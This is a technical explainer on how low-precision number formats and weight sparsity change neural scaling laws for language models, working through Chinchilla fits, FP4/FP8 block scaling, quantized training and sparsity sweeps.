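# How lower numerical precision and weight sparsity affect the scaling of model quality with compute

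## What scaling laws predict and how precision and sparsity could enter them

A neural scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a language model's quality from its size and the amount of text it is trained on. Developers use these formulas to plan runs that cost too much to repeat. The standard formulas assume that each number in the computation has 16 bits and that each weight, or adjustable number in the model, can take any value. Low-precision arithmetic reduces the cost of computation by using 8 or 4 bits per number, and weight sparsity does so by fixing a share of the weights at zero so that a processor can skip them. Both tend to make a model of a given size somewhat worse, and for large runs what matters most is how that damage changes with scale. If the damage is equivalent to making the model slightly smaller, developers can make up for it at any scale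 by using the saved compute to train a larger model. If it instead adds a fixed amount to the loss (the model's prediction error), the saved compute can't make up for it in a large enough run, because further scaling would reduce the loss by too little.

### The Chinchilla law

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, averaged over a large sample of text, so a lower loss is better. N is the number of parameters (the weights), D is the number of training tokens, and C is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND.

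Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this form to their final losses:

L = A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β) + E

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term with N is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the term with D is the loss added by training on a finite amount of data. The law is named after Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained to test it.

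The five constants come from a numerical search. According to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), the search runs an optimizer from every point of a grid (4,500 points in the original set-up) and keeps the constants with the smallest error on the logarithm of the loss. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that the original optimizer had stopped too early. Its refit has E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2085 and β = 0.366, with standard errors of about 0.02 on the exponents. The refit implies about 20 training tokens per parameter at the optimum, which matches the ratio used to train Chinchilla, while the original constants imply about 70.

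That optimum exists because, at a fixed budget, a larger model leaves room for fewer tokens. Setting D = C/(6N) and minimizing the loss over N gives

N_opt = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D_opt = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

With the corrected exponents N_opt grows as C^0.51 and D_opt as C^0.49, so model and data grow nearly in step. At 5.76 × 10^23 operations, the budget of the earlier model Gopher, the formulas give about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion and 1.4 trillion. Putting N_opt and D_opt back into the law yields the loss-compute frontier, the lowest loss reachable at each budget:

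L_opt(C) = E + K·C^(−κ), where κ = αβ/(α+β) ≈ 0.18

and K collects the constants. Ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss above E. On a plot of log(L − E) against log C the frontier is a straight line with slope −κ.

Twenty tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimizing training loss at a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. A developer who expects heavy use will overtrain, meaning train a smaller model on far more tokens, because a smaller model takes less compute to run. The fitted constants also depend on the set-up. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports E = 1.37 and α = 0.47 on the Cosmopedia text collection, and E = 2.40 and α = 0.71 on RedPajama.

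### Number formats and rounding

A floating-point number has a sign bit, exponent bits that set its order of magnitude, and mantissa bits that set how finely the format divides the range between consecutive powers of two. BF16, the usual 16-bit baseline, has 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits. Chinchilla was trained in BF16, with a stored 32-bit copy of the weights. FP8 comes in two versions, E4M3 (4 exponent bits, 3 mantissa bits) and E5M2. The 4-bit format, E2M1, can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

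With so coarse a grid, the result depends heavily on a scale factor. Quantizing a group of numbers means dividing them by a common scale, usually one that puts the largest on the top value of the grid, then rounding each quotient to the nearest grid value and storing the scale beside the results. Here are four numbers on the E2M1 grid with a scale of 0.90/6 = 0.15:

| Step | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
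| Original | 0.90 | −0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Divided by 0.15 | 6.00 | −2.07 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Rounded to the grid | 6 | −2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Multiplied by 0.15 | 0.90 | −0.30 | 0.075 | 0 |

The largest number is preserved exactly and the smallest becomes zero. If the first number had been 9.0, the scale would have been 1.5 and the other three would all have become zero. Because one outlier can turn its neighbours into zeros, block-scaled formats give each small group of numbers its own scale.

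*Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested the MX formats, an open industry standard, on more than two dozen benchmarks. In MXFP4, blocks of 32 E2M1 numbers share an 8-bit scale that must be a power of two. The nearest powers to 0.15 are 0.125 and 0.25. With a scale of 0.125, the 0.90 overflows the grid and comes back as 0.75. With 0.25, it comes back as 1.0 and the top grid value goes unused. NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 with an E4M3 scale, plus one 32-bit scale for the whole tensor (the array of numbers), so its scale can come close to 0.15. This finer scaling takes slightly more storage, 4.5 bits per number against 4.25 for MXFP4, by the formula in *MXCode* (2026), which divides the scale bits by the block size and adds the result to the element bits. At 8 bits, the power-of-two scale matters less because, as *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement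 Learning on Blackwell* (2026) points out, E4M3 spans about 18 doublings and can lose one without much harm, while E2M1 spans fewer than four.

NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports how much lower precision speeds up matrix multiplication on the company's chips. On GB200 chips, multiplication runs at 2 times the BF16 rate in MXFP8 and 4 times in the 4-bit formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4. On GB300 chips, the 4-bit formats reach 6 times the BF16 rate. These rates cover only the multiplications, so a whole training run speeds up by less.

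### The two passes and the three settings

Training alternates between two passes. In the forward pass each layer multiplies its inputs, the activations, by its weights, and the model arrives at a prediction. The backward pass computes gradients, which state how the loss would change with each weight. It needs two multiplications per layer, one for the gradient of the activations and one for the gradient of the weights. The 6ND operations therefore split into about 2ND forward and 4ND backward. If the forward pass runs s_f times faster and the backward pass s_b times faster, the whole speeds up by s, where

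1/s = (1/3)/s_f + (2/3)/s_b.

*Quartet* (Castro, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) calculates the training speedup, s, of moving from FP8 to FP4, assuming that halving the bits doubles the speed. The speedup is 1.2 if only the forward pass moves to FP4, 1.5 if only the backward pass does, and 2 if both do.

Rounding also disrupts training because it is a step function, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent gets no signal through it. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) describes as rounding in the forward pass and treating the rounding as an identity function in the backward pass. The optimizer applies the resulting gradient to a high-precision copy of the weights, where small updates add up until a weight crosses a rounding threshold. Because the backward pass ignores the rounding,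 the gradient is slightly wrong for the function that the model computes. *StableQAT* (2026) attributes biased and unstable updates to this mismatch, especially at very low bit widths.

Researchers quantize in three settings, and results from one do not carry over automatically to another.

- Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a finished model. Training costs what it always did.
- Quantization-aware training rounds the weights in every forward pass, so that the model adapts to the rounding. The multiplications still run in high precision, and training becomes no cheaper.
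- Quantized training rounds both inputs of the matrix multiplications, which lets the hardware run them in the cheaper format.

Labels vary between papers. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) uses "low-precision training" for the last setting, and its experiments simulate rounding only in the forward pass. A production run in low precision would also round the backward pass, so the paper's fits leave out any damage from that rounding.

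### Weight sparsity

Weight sparsity, S, is the fraction of individual weights fixed at zero. In unstructured sparsity, the zeros may fall anywhere in a weight matrix. N:M sparsity (where N and M are not parameter counts) allows at most N non-zero weights in each group of M consecutive weights, so a 2:4 pattern has at least two zeros in each group of four. *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025) defines both as a set fraction of zeros within each group of weights, whose size can vary.

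Small groups suit hardware, and NVIDIA's recent processors have circuits for the 2:4 pattern, but small groups also restrict which weights can stay nonzero. *Compression Scaling Laws* (Frantar, Evci and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this restriction on a 100-million-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens with half its weights at zero. The loss was 3.274 with the 2:4 pattern, 3.223 with a 64:128 pattern, and 3.224 when the zeros could fall anywhere in the tensor. The 2:4 pattern therefore raised the loss by 0.05 compared with free placement, while the 64:128 pattern had no measurable effect. Training used the straight-through estimator and reselected the nonzero weights before every forward pass, so a weight set to zero could return later. A mixture-of-experts model is sparse in a different sense, since it keeps all its weights but sends each token through only a few of its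 sub-networks.

### Four ways compression could enter the law

Compression, meaning either low precision or weight sparsity, could change the Chinchilla law in several ways. It could multiply the parameter count N or the number of training tokens D by some factor, change an exponent, add an error that remains at any scale, or add a penalty that grows with data. Under each form, the extra loss relative to an uncompressed model with the same N and D changes differently as training runs get larger.

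| Form | Change to the law | Extra loss as N grows | Extra loss as D grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier on N | N becomes ρ_N·N | shrinks | constant |
| Multiplier on D | D becomes ρ_D·D | constant | shrinks |
| Changed exponent | α becomes a smaller α′ (or β a smaller β′) | shrinks, but too slowly for any fixed ρ_N | constant |
| Persistent error | + ε | constant | constant |
| Penalty growing with data | + c·D^(γ_D)/N^(γ_N) | shrinks | grows |

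Frantar and colleagues propose the simplest form of the multiplier, in which a compressed parameter counts as ρ_N ordinary ones regardless of N and D. Castro and colleagues add ρ_D for the backward pass, reasoning that a less accurate gradient makes each token count for less. The penalty that grows with training data comes from Kumar and colleagues' work on post-training quantization. Their intuition is that a model trained on more data stores more information in its weights, so the same rounding does more harm.

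Something similar may happen during quantized training. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) reports a loss gap that widened throughout training, regardless of the technique used for the backward pass. This is weaker evidence than a series of completed runs would be, because Hoffmann and colleagues warn that the loss partway through a learning-rate schedule overstates the loss of a run planned to end there.

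*Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares seven earlier scaling laws. Four have multipliers, and two have a penalty that grows with data. None has a persistent error term, which Kim and colleagues add, and none lets compression change an exponent.

A small change in the exponent would be hard to detect, so the lack of an observed change does not rule one out. Suppose compression lowered the exponent from α = 0.348 to α′ = 0.340 and left A unchanged. This would be equivalent to multiplying the parameter count N by N^(α′/α − 1), which is 0.62 at a billion parameters and 0.53 at a trillion. In a sweep over a narrow range of model sizes, the multiplier would look constant. The change in α is also less than half its standard error in Besiroglu and colleagues' fit.

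### The s·ρ_N·ρ_D rule

Suppose now that compression enters only through multipliers, and that each operation becomes s times cheaper than in the 16-bit dense baseline. A compressed run then has

L = A·(ρ_N·N)^(−α) + B·(ρ_D·D)^(−β) + E, at a cost of C = 6ND/s.

Write N′ = ρ_N·N and D′ = ρ_D·D for the effective parameters and tokens. The loss is the ordinary Chinchilla loss of N′ and D′. Since ND = N′D′/(ρ_N·ρ_D), the cost becomes

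6·N′·D′ = s·ρ_N·ρ_D·C.

This is the uncompressed problem with a different budget. Spending C with compression buys what s·ρ_N·ρ_D·C would buy without it:

L_compressed(C) = L_opt(s·ρ_N·ρ_D·C).

On the logarithmic plot, compression shifts the frontier sideways by log(s·ρ_N·ρ_D) without changing its slope. It lowers the loss achievable with a given compute budget when s·ρ_N·ρ_D exceeds 1, and if it helps at one budget, it helps at every budget. The same reasoning applies to any loss that depends on compression only through N′ and D′, even if the loss is not a power law. This includes Castro and colleagues' version, which raises the sum of the two power-law terms to a further exponent.

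If s = 2, ρ_N = 0.8 and ρ_D = 0.9, values chosen only for illustration, the product sρ_Nρ_D is 1.44. The compressed run then reaches the same loss as an uncompressed run with 44 percent more compute. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, its loss above E is about 6 percent lower than without compression. The best compressed run has about 1.5 times the parameters and 1.3 times the tokens of the best uncompressed one. In general, compression multiplies the best ratio of tokens to parameters by ρ_N/ρ_D, because the 20-to-1 rule applies to effective tokens and parameters.

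For quantization-aware training, s is 1, so any ρ_N below 1 puts the product s·ρ_N below 1. The method therefore cannot improve the training frontier, and its benefit comes at inference. Weight sparsity could in principle reach s = 1/(1 − S), so setting half the weights to zero would improve the frontier whenever ρ_N exceeds one half. Without hardware that skips the zeros, s stays near 1 for weight sparsity too.

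Choosing among formats is equally simple under these assumptions. Each format has its own product, the largest product wins, and C plays no part in the comparison. Kumar and colleagues' law is a case in point. They take cost as proportional to the number of bits P, which means s = 16/P, and they fit ρ_N = (1 − e^(−P/γ))³, with one factor each for weights, activations and the attention cache. Maximizing s·ρ_N over P leads to the condition

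e^x = 1 + 3x, where x = P/γ,

and the solution is x ≈ 1.9. The best precision is 1.9γ at every budget. Their fitted curves, which include offsets that this formula omits, put it at 7 to 8 bits for integer formats.

### When the best precision depends on the budget

Add a persistent error ε to the same law, and write m for the product s·ρ_N·ρ_D. The compressed frontier becomes

L_compressed(C) = E + ε + K·(m·C)^(−κ).

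Compression beats the uncompressed frontier only while K·C^(−κ)·(1 − m^(−κ)) is larger than ε. The left side shrinks towards zero as C grows, while ε stays fixed, so the advantage disappears at some budget however large m is. With m = 1.44 and the corrected constants, compression lowers loss by about 0.01 at Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 operations. An ε of 0.01 would cancel that gain, and BF16 would be the better choice at larger budgets. Halving ε to 0.005 would raise the crossing budget by a factor of nearly 50, to about 2.7 × 10^25 operations, because that budget varies as ε^(−1/κ) and 1/κ is about 5.6. A small error in measuring ε therefore causes a much larger error in the predicted budget at which low precision stops helping.

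The same reasoning applies to choosing among low-precision formats. The format with the largest m is best at small compute budgets, and the one with the smallest ε is best at large budgets. If the second format uses more bits than the first, the best precision rises with compute, as Kim and colleagues' fitted law predicts.

A penalty that grows with data can have the same effect. Kumar and colleagues found γ_D and γ_N to be similar, so their post-training penalty depends mainly on D/N. This ratio stays near 20 along the compute-optimal frontier, so the penalty is nearly constant there and behaves like ε. For overtrained models, the penalty keeps rising as D/N increases.

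The rule also fails when model size is capped, even without a persistent error. The derivation assumed that a developer could use the saved compute for both a larger model and more tokens. If N is fixed, the savings can go only to tokens, which bring diminishing returns, while the reduction in effective parameters remains. Take an 8-billion-parameter model with s = 2, ρ_N = 0.8 and ρ_D = 1. The product is 1.6, so compression would always help if N could vary. With N fixed, the reduction in effective parameters adds 0.014 to the loss under the corrected constants. Doubling the tokens more than offsets this only if the uncompressed run would have used fewer than about 2.3 trillion tokens, or 290 per parameter. Llama-3-8B, a model of this size, used roughly 2,000 tokens per parameter, according to Kumar and colleagues. In their law, the best precision grows with the logarithm of the compute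 budget when N is fixed.

Capping memory has a different effect from capping N. Developers often care more about the memory that a finished model occupies, which is proportional to N·P, than about N itself. If N·P is fixed in Kumar and colleagues' cost model, the number of training tokens that a compute budget allows no longer depends on P. The best P then maximizes the effective parameters per bit, ρ_N/P, and is again 1.9γ at every budget.

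## Training sweeps over weight sparsity

The evidence that weight sparsity acts as a multiplier on model size begins with *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models* (Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind and IST Austria. The team trained 112 vision transformers (image classifiers) and 48 T5 language models, varying sparsity, model size and training length together. Most earlier work on pruning, the removal of weights from a network, had compared a sparse model with the dense model it came from. The team considered this unfair because the sparse model had received extra training, and a dense model of the same final size might have done just as well with that training. They therefore compared models with the same number of non-zero weights. In their scaling law, and in most of this section, N counts only the non-zero weights, so a model with N non-zero weights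 at 75 percent sparsity begins as a dense model of size 4N.

### The 2023 law

The language models ended with 1.3 million to 85 million non-zero weights and trained on up to 65 billion tokens. The vision models ended with 0.66 million to 42 million and trained on up to 1.8 billion images. Both sweeps covered sparsities of 0, 50, 75 and 87.5 percent. They used gradual magnitude pruning, in which the model trains dense for the first quarter of the run, has its smallest weights removed every 100 steps until the three-quarter mark, and then trains at the final sparsity to recover from the pruning.

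The law that the team fitted is

L(S, N, D) = (a_S·(1 − S)^(b_S) + c_S)·N^(−b_N) + (a_D/D)^(b_D) + c.

Sparsity affects only the bracket, which multiplies the model-size term. The last two terms are the data term and the irreducible loss of an ordinary scaling law. For T5 the fitted values are a_S = 16.8, b_S = 0.722, c_S = 45.0 and b_N = 0.245, so the bracket falls from 61.8 in a dense model towards 45.0 as S approaches 1. At a fixed number of non-zero weights, a sparser model therefore has a lower loss, because training selects those weights from a larger pool. The constant c_S limits this benefit, so N non-zero weights can match at most about 3.7N dense ones, however large the pool.

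The team chose this form after plotting loss, minus a rough floor of 1, against N on logarithmic axes. The curves for the four sparsities were nearly parallel. If sparsity makes each non-zero weight worth g dense ones, the size term becomes (gN)^(−b_N), which is the dense term times a constant. On such a plot, a constant factor shifts a curve without changing its slope. If sparsity changed the exponent instead, the curves would spread or converge as N grows, and if it caused an error that did not shrink with N, the sparse curves would flatten out at large N.

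Some of the paper's published perplexities (perplexity is the exponential of the loss) allow a rough check of whether the multiplier is constant. With 1.3 million non-zero weights, perplexity was 17.11 at 50 percent sparsity, 15.64 at 75 percent and 14.73 at 87.5 percent. With 42 million, it was 6.11, 5.87 and 5.81. If the multiplier is constant, the loss gap between two sparsities at the larger size should be 0.43 times the gap at the smaller size. The gap between 50 and 75 percent was 0.090 at the smaller size, which predicts 0.038 at the larger, and the measured gap was 0.040. Between 50 and 87.5 percent, the predicted gap is 0.064 and the measured gap was 0.050, so the benefit of the highest sparsity may fade a little with size.

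To test the law outside the fitted range, the team pruned a 2.3-billion-parameter T5 model to 75 percent sparsity, which left almost seven times as many non-zero weights as the largest model in the sweep had. The predicted loss was "quite close" to the measured loss, although the architecture and batch size had changed. This test covers only one model at one sparsity, and it checks the whole formula at once. According to the fitted coefficients, sparsity accounts for only about 0.08 of the predicted loss at that size, so this is a fairly weak test of the sparsity multiplier.

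### Equivalent dense sizes and N:M patterns

The bracket converts into an equivalent dense size, the size at which a dense model trained on the same data would reach the same loss. At 50, 75 and 87.5 percent sparsity, a T5 model with N non-zero weights matches a dense model with 1.59N, 2.16N and 2.63N weights, respectively. For the vision models, the multipliers were 1.60, 2.17 and 2.63. Frantar and colleagues attribute the close match to coincidence, but similar gains in two such different tasks suggest that the effect is general. The earlier Gopher project also found a size advantage of up to 2.5 times, at 90 percent sparsity, in a language model that generates text. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a study of how to make models easier to analyse, likewise found that a larger model with the same number of non-zero weights is more capable.

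Those figures apply when zeros may fall anywhere. For N:M patterns, the team refitted only a_S, b_S and c_S, using the runs with the smallest model or the shortest training. At 50 percent sparsity, the gain is 1.56 for the 2:4 pattern and 1.67 for 4:8. The 4:8 gain is higher than the gain with free placement, which should not happen for a restricted pattern, so the difference gives an idea of the noise. At 75 percent sparsity, the restriction reduces the gain far more, from 2.16 with free placement to 1.81 for 2:8 and 1.62 for 1:4. Going from 2:4 to 1:4 therefore doubles the size of the starting model but raises the gain only from 1.56 to 1.62.

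A larger test of the 2:4 pattern gave a worse result. In *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond*, Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues (2026) trained a billion-parameter Llama model at Meta with the pattern imposed on both feed-forward matrices of each layer throughout training. The pattern raised the final loss from 2.758 to 2.844. The comparison is at equal total size, so the relevant quantity is ρ_N. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, the rise of 0.086 implies a ρ_N of roughly 0.54, while the 2023 gain of 1.56 implies 0.78. The break-even value on perfect hardware is 0.5, but it is higher here because the attention layers stay dense. One likely reason for the difference between the two results is that the 2023 models trained dense before any weights were removed.

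Madhyastha and colleagues recovered the quality lost to sparsity by finishing training with dense steps. Their full recipe, which also makes the activations sparse, reached a loss of 2.755 at 1 billion parameters with half the steps sparse. At 7 billion parameters, 10,000 sparse steps followed by 38,000 dense ones gave a loss of 1.866, against 1.863 for the dense baseline. The finished models are dense, so the method reduces training compute but not model size.

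Pruning can also start from a finished dense model. *CAST* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) retrained LLaMA2-7B to the 2:4 pattern with 2 percent of its original training tokens, using the dense model as a teacher, and perplexity rose by only 0.09. An older method that prunes in one step without retraining had cut the same model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 45.3 to 27.6 percent, close to guessing. Retraining saves compute only if the dense model already exists. In the 2023 vision experiments, sparsifying from scratch took over four times as much data as pruning an existing model to 50 percent sparsity, but only about a quarter as much when the existing model's own training was included.

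### Whether the gain pays for its training cost

A gain of 1.59 doesn't mean that sparsity saves training compute, because gradual pruning has to train the larger starting model first. Frantar and colleagues express this cost as a multiple of what a dense model of size N costs for the same number of tokens:

c_mul(S) = (0.25 + 0.50·(1 − 0.75·S))/(1 − S) + 0.25.

The first 0.25 in the formula represents the first quarter of the run, when the model is dense and has size N/(1 − S). During the middle half, the model keeps on average a fraction 1 − 0.75·S of its weights. The final 0.25 represents the last quarter, when the model has size N. The formula assumes that the hardware skips every zero as soon as it appears.

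A T5 model that ends with 100 million non-zero weights at 50 percent sparsity starts with 200 million. It performs like a dense model with 159 million weights and takes as much compute to train as a dense model with 137.5 million, so the ratio of the two sizes is 1.16. On hardware that multiplies the zeros like any other number, training would take as much compute as for a dense model with 200 million weights, and the ratio would fall to 0.80. The table repeats the calculation for the three sparsities. The ratios do not appear in the paper but follow from its published figures.

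| Final sparsity | Equivalent dense size | Training cost, zeros skipped | Gain over cost, zeros skipped | Training cost, zeros not skipped | Gain over cost, zeros not skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.59N | 1.375 | 1.16 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 2.16N | 2.125 | 1.02 | 4 | 0.54 |
| 87.5% | 2.63N | 3.625 | 0.73 | 8 | 0.33 |

These ratios are the product s·ρ_N. At 50 percent sparsity, ρ_N is 0.80 relative to the starting model and the ideal speedup s is 1.45, which gives a ratio of 1.16. If the law holds, sparsity on perfect hardware therefore improves the loss-compute frontier by at most as much as 16 percent more compute would. At 75 percent the advantage is within the noise, and at 87.5 percent, sparsity is a disadvantage. The ratio is 1.13 for the 2:4 pattern and 0.76 for 1:4.

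When the hardware does not skip zeros, every ratio is below 1, and a developer who can choose any model size should train a dense model. Sparsity then makes sense only if the finished model's size is capped, for example because it must fit on a certain device or will serve so many requests that inference makes up most of the total cost.

### Optimal sparsity at a fixed final size

Frantar and colleagues define the optimal sparsity as the one with the lowest loss for a given number of non-zero weights N and training budget C. This optimum rises with C. Extra compute can only train a dense model of fixed size on more tokens, with diminishing returns. Sparse training can instead use that compute to start from a larger model, train it on fewer tokens, and end with N better-chosen weights. The reduction in tokens matters less in longer planned runs.

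If training costs as much as it would for the dense starting model, the best density has a simple form:

1 − S_opt ∝ (C/6N)^(−b_D/(b_D + b_S)).

With the T5 coefficients, the optimal density scales as the budget to the power of about −0.22, so it halves each time the budget grows by a factor of a little over 20. The same coefficients imply that sparsity becomes worthwhile at about 3 times the compute-optimal training length. The paper reports that 50 percent sparsity becomes optimal at about 70 times that length for T5 and 5 times for the vision models. On hardware that skips zeros, these thresholds fall to less than 3 times for T5 and less than 2 times for vision.

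Training for 70 times the compute-optimal length is long but has precedent, since Llama-3-8B trained for about 100 times that length. If the T5 fit carried over to a model with 8 billion non-zero weights, that model would do best at slightly over 50 percent sparsity, even without sparse hardware. The improvement in loss would be small, under 0.01 by the same coefficients.

The preference for longer training also explains a much larger gain that the chip maker Cerebras reported in 2022. Its sparse model appeared to match a dense one with five times as many parameters, but had trained on more than five times as much data. For that set-up, the T5 law predicts a loss of 1.48 for the sparse model and 1.54 for the dense one, so much of the advantage would come from the additional data.

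### Average parameter count

Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, proposed a simpler law that has no sparsity term at all. They keep the Chinchilla formula and replace N by N̄, the number of remaining weights averaged over the whole of training:

L = A·N̄^(−α) + B·D^(−β) + E.

The scaling law was fitted to 30 runs, covering three starting sizes (58, 162 and 468 million parameters), five sparsities from 0 to 80 percent, and two training lengths, one over 10 times and the other over 20 times the compute-optimal length. Its predictions of loss were off by 0.016 on average, ranging from 0.007 for dense models to 0.03 at 60 percent sparsity. The runs used the best of more than 80 pruning configurations. Starting to prune after a quarter of the compute and stopping after three quarters came within 0.01 of the best loss, which supports the schedule used in the 2023 sweeps.

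Jin and colleagues provided more direct evidence by training pairs of sparse and dense models with the same average parameter count over training and the same number of tokens. Each pair finished with similar loss. In the largest pair, the sparse model started with 1.14 billion parameters and lost half of them, leaving the dense model with 1.34 times as many weights at the end. The sparse model scored 2.44 and the dense model 2.46. (The paper calls these figures perplexities, but values that low look more like losses.) On four standard benchmarks, the two averaged 42.42 and 42.45 percent.

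This law makes a more specific prediction than the 2023 law. The average parameter count divided by the final count is exactly c_mul, because compute per token is proportional to the number of weights in use. A gradually pruned model should then match a dense model of size c_mul·N, and each ratio in the "zeros skipped" column of the table should equal 1. In that case, sparsity does not change the loss-compute frontier, even on hardware that skips every zero, but it gives a smaller finished model for the same training compute. At 80 percent sparsity, the finished model is half the size of the dense model it matches.

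The two laws nearly agree at 75 percent sparsity, where the gains are 2.16 and 2.125. At 50 percent, they differ by 16 percent in effective parameters. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, this changes the loss by about 0.02 to 0.04 for models of the sizes Jin and colleagues trained. The prediction errors in their study are nearly as large, so their fit can't show whether the true ratio at 50 percent is 1.16 or 1. The laws disagree most at 87.5 percent, which is outside the study's data.

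Their theoretical argument for using the average number of weights is not conclusive either. They add up the fall in loss over the steps of a run, where each step contributes in proportion to N_k·C^(−α−1), N_k is the current number of weights, and C is the compute spent so far. They get a plain average of N_k by treating the factor C^(−α−1) as constant. But with their estimate of α for most of the run, 0.203, that factor falls more than fivefold between the point where a quarter of the compute has been spent and the end. A plain average also can't be right for every schedule, since a model that lost most of its weights in the last few steps would have a high average but a very high loss. The law is best read as an empirical rule for well-timed gradual pruning.

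The rule still matters a great deal to a developer who expects heavy use. Suppose the target is a loss of 1.89 and the finished model will process 100 trillion tokens. The best dense plan is to train a 23.5-billion-parameter model on 24.4 trillion tokens. The best plan at 80 percent sparsity is to train a model that averages 28 billion parameters over 16.6 trillion tokens and ends with 14 billion. The sparse plan needs 31 percent less total compute than the dense one, if the hardware skips the zero weights during both training and inference.

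### Sparse from the first step

A model that is sparse throughout training avoids the compute of an initial dense phase. On hardware that skips zeros, its training compute is 6ND, where N is the number of non-zero weights, so the entire dense-size gain becomes a compute saving. But it is hard to choose which weights to keep at the start of training, when it isn't yet clear which ones matter. Dynamic sparse training therefore revises the choice at regular intervals, dropping the smallest active weights and activating the same number of others.

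Dynamic sparse training, which changes which weights are zero as training proceeds, works badly with language models unless the optimizer is adapted to it. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity*, traced sudden jumps in the loss to newly activated weights. Adam, the standard optimizer, scales each weight's update by a running record of its gradients. A new weight has no such record, so its first update is about 3.2 times the learning rate. Resetting Adam's step counter for those weights, increasing their learning rate gradually and raising the overall rate by a factor of 1/√(1 − S), where S is the fraction of weights at zero, removed most of the damage. For a 350-million-parameter model with half its weights at zero, these changes lowered perplexity from 24.71 to 21.61. Keeping a fixed random set of weights gave 22.90, which was better than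 the uncorrected dynamic method.

That improvement lowers the loss by 0.134. By the corrected Chinchilla constants, that is equivalent at this size to raising ρ_N from about 0.43 to 0.8. With an ideal speedup of 2, sparsity would be counterproductive at the lower value and clearly worthwhile at the higher one. An optimizer setting can thus change whether sparsity appears worthwhile in a scaling sweep.

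Xiao and colleagues also found that the gap between sparse and dense models of equal total size narrows as models grow from 130 million to a billion parameters, and they conclude that larger models tolerate sparsity better. But the gap would narrow even if ρ_N were constant, because the whole size term shrinks as models grow, so the narrowing is not evidence that ρ_N improves with scale.

Learning rates are also a problem for fixed sparsity. When most weights in a layer are zero, each output sums fewer terms and the signal shrinks from layer to layer. Dey, Bergsma and Hestness (2024), in *Sparse maximal update parameterization*, showed that both the variance of the initial weights and the learning rate should grow as 1/(1 − S) to correct for this, where S is the sparsity. At 99.2 percent sparsity, the correction lowered the loss by up to 11.9 percent compared with the usual settings. They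 warn that the common practice of reusing settings tuned for dense models can leave a comparison inconclusive or even reverse it. Gradual pruning seems less sensitive to these settings, perhaps because it begins with a dense model. Jin and colleagues found that the best learning rate and batch size for dense models gave their pruned models a loss within 0.01 of the best.

### Sparse training on repeated data

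Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran the largest sweep over models that are sparse from the start, to study training when text is scarce. The 500 runs in *When Data Is Scarce* used 520 million, 1.3 billion or 2.6 billion unique tokens, repeated for up to 16 epochs (full passes through the data). The models had 15 million to 960 million non-zero weights and sparsity (S) of up to 93.75 percent, and the researchers raised the learning rate by a factor of 1/(1 − S).

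For data seen only once, their law is

L = A·((1 − S)^ϵ + P·S^μ)·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β) + E,

where ϵ is a fitted exponent and not the persistent error ε. As in the 2023 law, sparsity multiplies the size term and leaves the rest alone. With the fitted values (ϵ = −0.010, P = −0.273, μ = 0.847, α = 0.327), N non-zero weights are worth about 1.6N dense ones at 50 percent sparsity, 2.0N at 75 and 2.2N at 87.5. The first two are close to the 2023 gains of 1.59 and 2.16, even though the architecture, the training task and the sparsification method all differ. They conflict with the average-parameter rule if one extends it to this setting. A model with constant sparsity has an average count of N, so the rule would predict no gain at all.

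With no compute spent on a dense start, s·ρ_N on perfect hardware equals these gains, which are far better than the 1.16 for gradual pruning. Without sparse hardware, s·ρ_N falls to 0.81, 0.50 and 0.27, about the same as before.

Wu and colleagues state that sparsity leaves the exponents of compute-optimal scaling unchanged. This follows from the formula they chose, which uses the same α and β at every sparsity level. The formula fits well (R² of 0.98), so the data are consistent with shared exponents, but the team does not report a fit in which the exponents could vary.

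Repetition enters through an effective number of tokens,

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*)),

where U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of repeats after the first pass, and R\* a constant that sets how soon repeats lose their value. The fitted R\* is 4.4 for dense models and 6.9 at 50 percent sparsity. Sixteen epochs are then worth about 5.3 epochs of fresh text to a dense model and 7.1 to a half-sparse one. That amounts to a data multiplier ρ_D of about 1.35. At 4 epochs the same formula gives only 1.08, and with a single epoch ρ_D is 1. So when unique text is limited, the benefit of sparsity is no longer a fixed sideways shift of the frontier. It grows with the budget, because larger budgets mean more repetition. A similar saturation applies to models that are very large for their data, and there high sparsity does harm, which keeps the best sparsity moderate.

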